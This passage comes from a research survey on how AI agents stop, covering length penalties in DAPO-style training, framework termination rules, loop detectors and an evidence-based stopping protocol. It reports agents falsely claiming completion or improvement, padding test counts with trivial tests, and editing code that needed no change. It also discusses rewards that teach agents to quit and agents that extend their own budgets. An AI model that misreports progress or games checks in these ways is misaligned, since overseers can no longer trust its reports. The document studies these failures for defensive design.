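| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 to 0.654 |

Failures fell in all five models, though the paper gives two different rates for olmOCR. The result for Gemma is too large to be due to chance. The paper's headline reduction of 87.6%, for Nanonets, is a difference of seven pages. The smaller Qwen model also lost some quality.

The comparison doesn't show how much the looping examples contributed, because the pairs also taught the models to prefer more accurate transcriptions. A second DPO run without looping examples would separate the two effects. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't reliably teach the models to stop. The smaller Qwen model failed on 3 pages before fine-tuning and 16 afterward, even though its transcriptions improved a lot.

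### Rewards and the length limit

In reinforcement learning, an answer that reaches the length limit is a problem because the program cuts it off, so no one knows how it would have ended.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, describes how its developers handled this when training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. A correct final answer scored 1 and anything else scored −1. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. At first, the developers also penalised every attempt that reached the length limit, so a sound proof that needed another hundred tokens could score as low as a repetition loop.

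They first tried *overlong filtering*, which leaves unfinished attempts out of training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 30% to 36%. Later they added a gradual penalty that depends on an answer's length:

| Length in tokens | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 | Rises evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Over 20,480 | 1 |

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the middle range, so it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. This gain depends on the changes that came before it, and accuracy doesn't measure how many loops disappeared.

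Another change gave every token equal weight in the loss. The original method averaged the loss within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so a token in a 10,000-token loop counted only a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. The developers had noticed that very long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words, which this method hardly discouraged. Equal weighting raised accuracy by only one point, but it made training more stable and made length grow more healthily.

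The gradual penalty can also teach a model to answer too soon. Suppose a model has written 16,384 tokens and would be right 70% of the time if it answered now. Checking its work would take another 2,048 tokens and raise this to 90%. Under these rewards, the model would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by answering now and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3 by checking first. At this point, a 2,048-token check raises the average reward only if it improves the chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points.

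*VL Norm* (2025) reports a trade-off of this kind in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, a task that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic. Overlong filtering led to the longest answers, probably because answers that ran over the limit were no longer penalized. The gradual penalty led to the shortest answers, which limited the model's exploration and performance. Neither method worked well on this task, so DAPO's gains may not carry over to other models and problems.

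### Stopping without quitting

All of these results concern single outputs. An agent has more ways to end a run, since it can finish the task, ask for help or report that the task can't be done. DAPO's rewards would discourage giving that report. An honest "I can't solve this" scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with little chance of being right is a better choice.

A reward for agents could instead give 1 for finishing a task, 0.5 for correctly reporting that it is impossible, 0 for giving up on a task that could be done, and −1 for falsely claiming success. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the task is impossible and a 50% chance that it will succeed if it continues. The expected reward is 0.1 for giving up and 0.5 for continuing. After many failed attempts, those chances might be 70% and 10%, which makes the expected reward 0.35 for giving up and 0.1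 for continuing. If the agent could finish the task by asking the user for a missing password, and asking subtracts 0.1 from the reward, then asking would earn 0.9, more than either.

The risk is that the agent learns to quit every time. Quitting, like backtracking in a proof, looks much the same in every task, so it is probably easier to learn than solving the tasks. Suppose 40% of the training tasks are impossible and the agent can't yet tell which. Always quitting earns 0.5 on each impossible task, or 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average. Always trying earns 0.6 times the agent's success rate on the possible tasks, so quitting earns more reward until the agent can solve a third of them.

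An agent that quits early in training may never discover what it could have done. The method that *DAPO* builds on learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same task, so if the agent gives up in every attempt, it learns nothing from that task. Developers could reduce this risk by starting with tasks the agent can mostly do and gradually adding impossible ones. They could make the impossible tasks by removing something essential, such as a file, from possible ones. The instructions would be the same in both versions, so the agent would have to investigate before giving up.

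Developers can also charge for each step. Suppose an agent is looking for a bug, finding it is worth 1, and giving up is worth 0. Its chance of finding the bug is 30% on the first step, then 20%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2% on later steps if it hasn't succeeded yet. The table shows the average reward, after costs, if the agent gives up after a given number of steps:

| Maximum steps | Chance of success | Free steps | Cost of 0.05 per step | Cost of 0.10 per step |
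|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.51 | 0.39 | **0.28** |
| 4 | 54% | 0.54 | **0.40** | 0.27 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 57% | **0.57** | 0.39 | 0.20 |

In this example, the agent should continue as long as its chance of success on the next step is greater than the penalty for taking that step. With no penalty, it has no reason to give up. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, it should stop after four steps, and with a penalty of 0.10, after three.

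That rule works only because the chance of success keeps falling. Suppose the agent has to read two files before it can try a fix that works 60% of the time. The first two steps have no chance of success, so an agent following the rule would quit immediately. An agent that looks ahead would continue as long as the penalties for the three steps total less than 0.6, or 0.2 each. If the penalties were higher, quitting immediately would be the best choice, and training would teach the agent to do so.

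Long tasks therefore need a very small penalty per step. A task that takes 200 steps and succeeds 90% of the time is worth starting only if the penalty is less than 0.0045 per step. Even at 0.0045, 20 useless steps would reduce the total reward by only 0.09, which is a weak deterrent. An extra penalty for repeating a call that returned the same result would target stalls more directly. But it would also penalize the agent for checking on a long computation, and the agent might learn to avoid it by changing an irrelevant detail of each call.

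## How should an agent's stopping be designed and tested?

Good rewards can make an agent more likely to stop at the right time, but the program that runs it still needs a rule for ending the run. The easiest rule is to end the run when the agent signals that it has finished, and most toolkits for building agents do roughly that.

### Who decides that an agent is finished?

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports how 17 agent frameworks end a run. In 13 of them, the decision to stop depends on the model's output. In OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for example, a reply without a tool call counts as the final answer. Hugging Face's smolagents requires the model to call a tool named "final_answer", and CAMEL searches the reply for the text "CAMEL_TASK_DONE".

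In three other frameworks, the developer's code decides when a run ends, for instance when a workflow reaches a stop event. The last framework's documentation gives a maximum number of rounds but doesn't explain how a normal run ends. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover a range of designs, so 13 in 17 isn't an estimate for agents in general.

Many frameworks also limit the number of steps. Vercel's AI SDK stops after 20 steps by default, and OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, stops after 500. A limit ends the run regardless of what the model writes, but reaching it doesn't mean the task is done.

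The no-tool-call rule is convenient, but it ends the run whenever the model writes a message without calling a tool, even if the task is unfinished. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting and tell the participants might move it and then write "Next I'll notify everyone" without calling the tool. The run would end before anyone was notified. OpenHands would record this run as finished, although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. Requiring a completion call prevents this, but the model still decides when to make the call.

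Wang and colleagues compared several rules on two-step scheduling and support tasks, with eight models and 576 runs per rule. Under the no-tool-call rule, agents completed 53.8% of the tasks, and 45.5% of runs ended up waiting for a user who had nothing to add. Completion rose to 81.1% when the program checked the state of the task and told the agent to carry on, using default values for anything missing. With the same check but no permission to use defaults, completion was only 40.8%.

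### How accurately do agents report their progress?

A model that decides when to stop must be able to assess its progress. Wang and colleagues tested this with τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a slow phone connection. They told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, indicating that it needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point and reading the state of the simulated phone system.

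Of the eleven models that ran the full test, four mostly left the tag out. The other seven included it at least 93% of the time. These are the shares of correct tags for five of those seven:

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |
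| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra allow for some extra formatting that these models put around their replies. Under strict scoring, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, so a program that expected a bare tag would have got no usable information from its replies.

The errors partway through a task are less serious than they look. Most of the wrong tags were for an earlier stage, and the categories overlap. An agent that has changed one setting and then asks the customer a question is still gathering information, so the "needs information" tag is defensible, and it wouldn't end the run. The dangerous error is tagging a task "completed" too early, which made up 10–18% of the wrong tags in the five models that did worst at this stage. For GPT-4.1, that works out to between 9% and 17% of its messages partway through a task.

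The newer models' errors after completion would cause false continuation instead. GPT-6 Astra did not report completion in any of the 42 cases where the system was working but the customer hadn't yet said so. Those errors are defensible, since a careful support worker might also wait for confirmation.

Models' completion reports can also change when the task doesn't. In a scripted experiment, nine models had finished the first of two steps. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the second step and said another system would handle it, the rate of false "completed" reports rose from 6% to 64%. Some models may have meant that their own part was done, which is reasonable, but a program that relied on the tag would have ended the run with the second step undone.

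### Asking for evidence

A program can require an agent to show evidence that its task is done before letting it stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind, called evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, the developer lists the answers that the task requires and the calculations that may produce them. During the run, the program records every tool result. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that gives each answer, the records that support it and the calculation used to get the answer from those records.

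Suppose the task is to find how many more bicycles a shop in Leeds sold in May than a shop in York. The certificate might give 25 as the answer, cite one record with 212 sales and another with 187, and list subtraction as the calculation. The program checks that both queries succeeded and that both records exist and cover the right shops and month, then repeats the subtraction. If the York figure is for April, the program rejects the certificate, gives the agent the reason and lets it continue.

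Liu tested the rule on 24 tasks of this kind. Each task had two starting points, one where the agent already had everything it needed and one where something was missing or wrong. Liu ran four stopping policies from each starting point with three random seeds, for a total of 24 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 576 runs, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main analysis excludes two tasks that tested a fault outside the rule's guarantees, leaving 66 runs per policy from each starting point.

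| Policy | Premature stops (of 66) | False continuations (of 66) | Supported answers (of 132) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple critic with permissive rules | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| Same critic, with a chance to recover | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model that reads the whole record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The language model that read the whole record made fewer premature stops than the simple critic, but it sent the agent back to work in 21 of the 66 runs where the evidence was complete. The evidence rule made neither error. It used 0.9 more turns, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the critic that allowed recovery, and cost a quarter of a cent more.

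The evidence rule reduced premature stops much more than it increased supported answers. Assuming every run that started with complete evidence ended in a supported answer, the rule produced supported answers in 31 of the 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence, compared with 26 for the critic that allowed recovery. The other 35 runs under the rule must then have ended with no accepted answer. So the rule mostly replaced unsupported answers with no answer, which is an improvement if somebody is going to rely on the result.

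Zero premature stops in 66 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 4%, and the uncertainty is even larger because the runs cover only 22 tasks. Most of the faults were also ones the certificate's checks were built to catch. The method can't detect a tool that returns false data or a requirement the developer forgot to list. It also doesn't suit a task like "make this essay better", for which nobody can list the required answers in advance.

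### Limits and checks from outside

Other controls don't require the agent's cooperation. The simplest are limits on steps, time and money. A program needs more than one, because a 50-step limit won't stop a single command that hangs for six hours or a step that triggers a thousand paid calls. Hou and colleagues stress that the limit must also cover the whole loop. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a program that first tries the stopping signals that use the fewest resources, then more demanding ones, with a final limit that no setting can switch off.

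A repeated-call check reacts sooner than a step limit. The program turns each tool call and its arguments into a short fingerprint and looks for repeats. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a check that keeps the last 20 fingerprints and catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added it after agents kept trying to read files that didn't exist, a loop their step limits were too coarse to catch.

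Small differences between these checks can affect which repetitions they catch. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* responds when the same action gives the same result four times, or the same error three times. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the program sends a reminder after five identical calls but ends the run only after eight identical failures. Under those rules, the agent at Funnel that ran one successful query 254 times would have received a single reminder and continued. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* counts a repeat only if the model has received the previous result, so five identical calls sent at once count as one.

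A no-progress check measures progress on the task, such as the number of passing tests, instead of looking for repeated calls. In this invented trace, an agent has to fix a program with 12 tests, 9 of which pass at the start. The repeated-call check sends the agent a reminder after four identical calls in a row, and the no-progress check sends one after ten steps without a rise in the number of passing tests. The step limit ends the run after 40 steps.

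| Steps | What the agent does | Tests passing | First control to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Reads the code and fixes one fault | 10 of 12 | None |
| 7–10 | Opens the same missing log file four times | 10 of 12 | Repeated-call check, at step 10 |
| 11–16 | Rewrites a function in three ways, running the tests after each | 10 of 12 | No-progress check, at step 16 |
| 17–40 | Writes 12 trivial new tests, running all the tests after each | Rises to 22 of 24 | Step limit, at step 40 |

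The repeated-call check misses the rewrites because each edit is different. The no-progress check misses the last phase because the number of passing tests keeps rising while the two original failures remain. It would catch this phase if it counted only the original 12 tests. If the tests had hung at step 12, only a time limit would have helped.

These checks can also interrupt healthy runs. A repeated-call check will flag an agent that is waiting for a long computation, and a no-progress check can trigger too early. In *Termination Lag* by Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder typically made its first edit at step 30, and in 82% of the runs that reached a correct solution, that first edit was correct. A ten-step check on test results would have interrupted most of these runs while the agent was still reading.

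A no-progress check has to rely on evidence from outside the agent. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent try to improve a product for simulated users over 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement every time, but 56% of the cycles brought none. Having a strong model read the agent's work didn't solve the problem, since 44% of the changes it accepted made the product worse. On a second task, where the text itself showed whether a change had worked, the same judge made no such mistakes. This was a small pilot, but the difference makes sense because reading the work doesn't show how users reacted.

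When a check detects repeated calls, a reminder is worth trying before ending the run. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing genetic data, a reminder stopped the repetition in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two continued until they reached the call limit.

### Solvable, finished and impossible tasks

Most benchmarks contain only tasks that an agent can do and grade only the final result, so they reveal little about stopping. Cim and colleagues saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In their main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a successful run came after the code was already correct. The agents spent most of that time running tests and rereading files. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct solution, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

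Some of the extra work is useful, because an agent can't see the hidden tests and has to check its work itself. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines the error more narrowly, as continuing to act after giving a final answer. An agent that fixes the code at step 30, tests it until step 48 and then submits has 18 extra steps under the first definition and none under the second.

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a stopping rule on recorded runs. A rule that only ends a run can't affect anything before that point, so researchers can replay a recorded run, stop it where the rule would have stopped it, and grade the code at that point. Because the shortened and full versions come from the same run, chance differences mostly cancel out. Detecting a change of two percentage points takes 56 tasks this way, compared with about 1,200 if every version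 needs new runs.

The effect on the success rate is

Δ*Q* = −*r* × *u* × δ,

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the code again, and δ is how much more often those later changes repair the code than break it. If a rule stops 80% of runs, the agent would have changed 40% of them, and the net repair rate is 10%, success falls by 3.2 points. If the agent would have changed only 10%, it falls by 0.8.

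Yang and colleagues tried a rule that stops the agent once the same code has passed the agent's own tests twice. On 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, though the true loss could be more than two points.

Agents can also fail to recognize when a task needs no work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35–65% of cases. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, raised the rate at which it correctly made no change from 61% to 89%. But when the earlier fix was faulty, the same instruction raised the rate at which it wrongly made no change from 77% to 94%.

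Impossible tasks show the same trade-off. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put obstacles in the way of ordinary repairs, such as a source folder that the agent couldn't write to. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had enough evidence to recognise this in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average, but 34.0% of runs still continued to the 80-step limit. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, along with instructions to use it, cut this to 6.7%. It also led to ten premature hand-offs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

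An agent that always gave up would score perfectly on the finished tasks and badly on the rest, so a fair test has to include all these task types.

### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these methods and is not an established standard. It starts with 100 small programs that each contain a known fault, and makes four versions of each, all with the same instructions. Three of the four versions have no program to repair.

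| Kind of run | Set-up | Right ending |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | The fault is present | Fix it and stop |
| Solvable after a delay | The first two tool calls fail | Try again, fix it and stop |
| Already finished | Somebody has fixed the fault | Report that and change nothing |
| Impossible | The agent can't write to the files | Report the obstacle and stop |
| No task | "Do whatever you like" | None |
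| Self-referential, with an end | "Write 20 observations about how you work" | Stop after 20 |
| Self-referential, without an end | "Keep writing observations about how you work" | None |

The two self-referential prompts need matching prompts on another subject, such as rivers. Half of the runs without a task should let the model end the conversation, since copies of Claude that had this option used it after about seven turns.

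Researchers should report premature stops and false continuations separately for each kind of run, because an average would let one cancel out the other. They should also report how many runs each limit ended. To measure repetition, they could count messages in which a 30-gram appears at least 20 times, and runs in which the same call returns the same result at least four times. Judges would have to look for semantic loops. When a run has no right ending, researchers should use only the repetition counts and compare them over the same number of tokens.

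The report should also give the temperature, any truncation sampling or repetition penalty, the limits, and whether the program deletes old messages. One set of runs should use the developer's recommended settings, and another should use greedy decoding if the model allows it. If no loops are found, the report should state the number of runs, because finding none in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of 3%.

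### How cut-off runs hide loops

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 solvable tasks with a limit of 100 steps per task, and runs that end on their own take 20 steps on average.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task and stopped | 60 | 60 |
| Stopped with a wrong answer | 35 | 10 |
| Reached the limit while looping | 1 | 24 |
| Reached the limit without looping | 4 | 6 |
| Total steps | 2,400 | 4,400 |

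A benchmark that counts every cut-off run as an ordinary failure scores both agents at 60%, even though B loops 24 times as often as A and uses 83% more steps. The agents also need different remedies, since A's failures are mostly mistakes, while B's mostly come from not stopping.

Leaving out the cut-off runs is worse. A's score becomes 60 out of 95, or 63%, and B's becomes 60 out of 70, or 86%, so B looks much better even though it loops more. A benchmark that grades whatever code exists at the limit can even count a loop as a success. An agent that fixed the fault at step 30 and then ran the same test 70 times would get full marks.

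### Instructions to continue indefinitely

Some agents aren't supposed to finish. An agent asked to watch a website for price changes until further notice isn't failing if it is still running a month later. A week without price changes is a valid result, and an agent that stopped because nothing had changed would have failed at the job.

A model told to "keep writing about your own thoughts" will probably run out of things to write, and nothing outside the model will change to give it more. The user presumably wants new thoughts rather than repeats of the same one, so a model that has started to repeat itself should say so and pause, even though the instruction, taken literally, requires it to continue. Pausing is better than ending the run because the user may have wanted the repetition, for instance to study it.

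The opposite mistake is to take on more work after the job is finished. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) is based on the principle that an instruction stops authorising actions once its task is finished. Under this principle, an agent that has repaired a login page is not authorised to redesign it, even if it has budget left.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user can set a goal, and a separate model checks after each turn whether the agent has reached it. The goal also ends if that model judges it impossible, or if an error occurs that the user has to fix. This works well for a goal like "all the tests pass" but would work poorly for "keep improving the website", since a model that only reads the agent's work can't determine whether visitors like the changes.

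For instructions with no end point, it seems sensible to divide control over stopping three ways. The agent may pause and ask, but it shouldn't extend its own budget or restart itself after reaching a limit. The person who gave the instruction can end or renew it. Whoever pays for the computing sets a maximum that neither the agent nor that person can exceed. An indefinite instruction could run for a fixed period or budget, such as 30 days or $50, and lapse unless somebody renews it. If a lapse would be dangerous, as with an agent that monitors a gas alarm, the program should alert a person well before the limit and hand the job to a backup if nobody replies.
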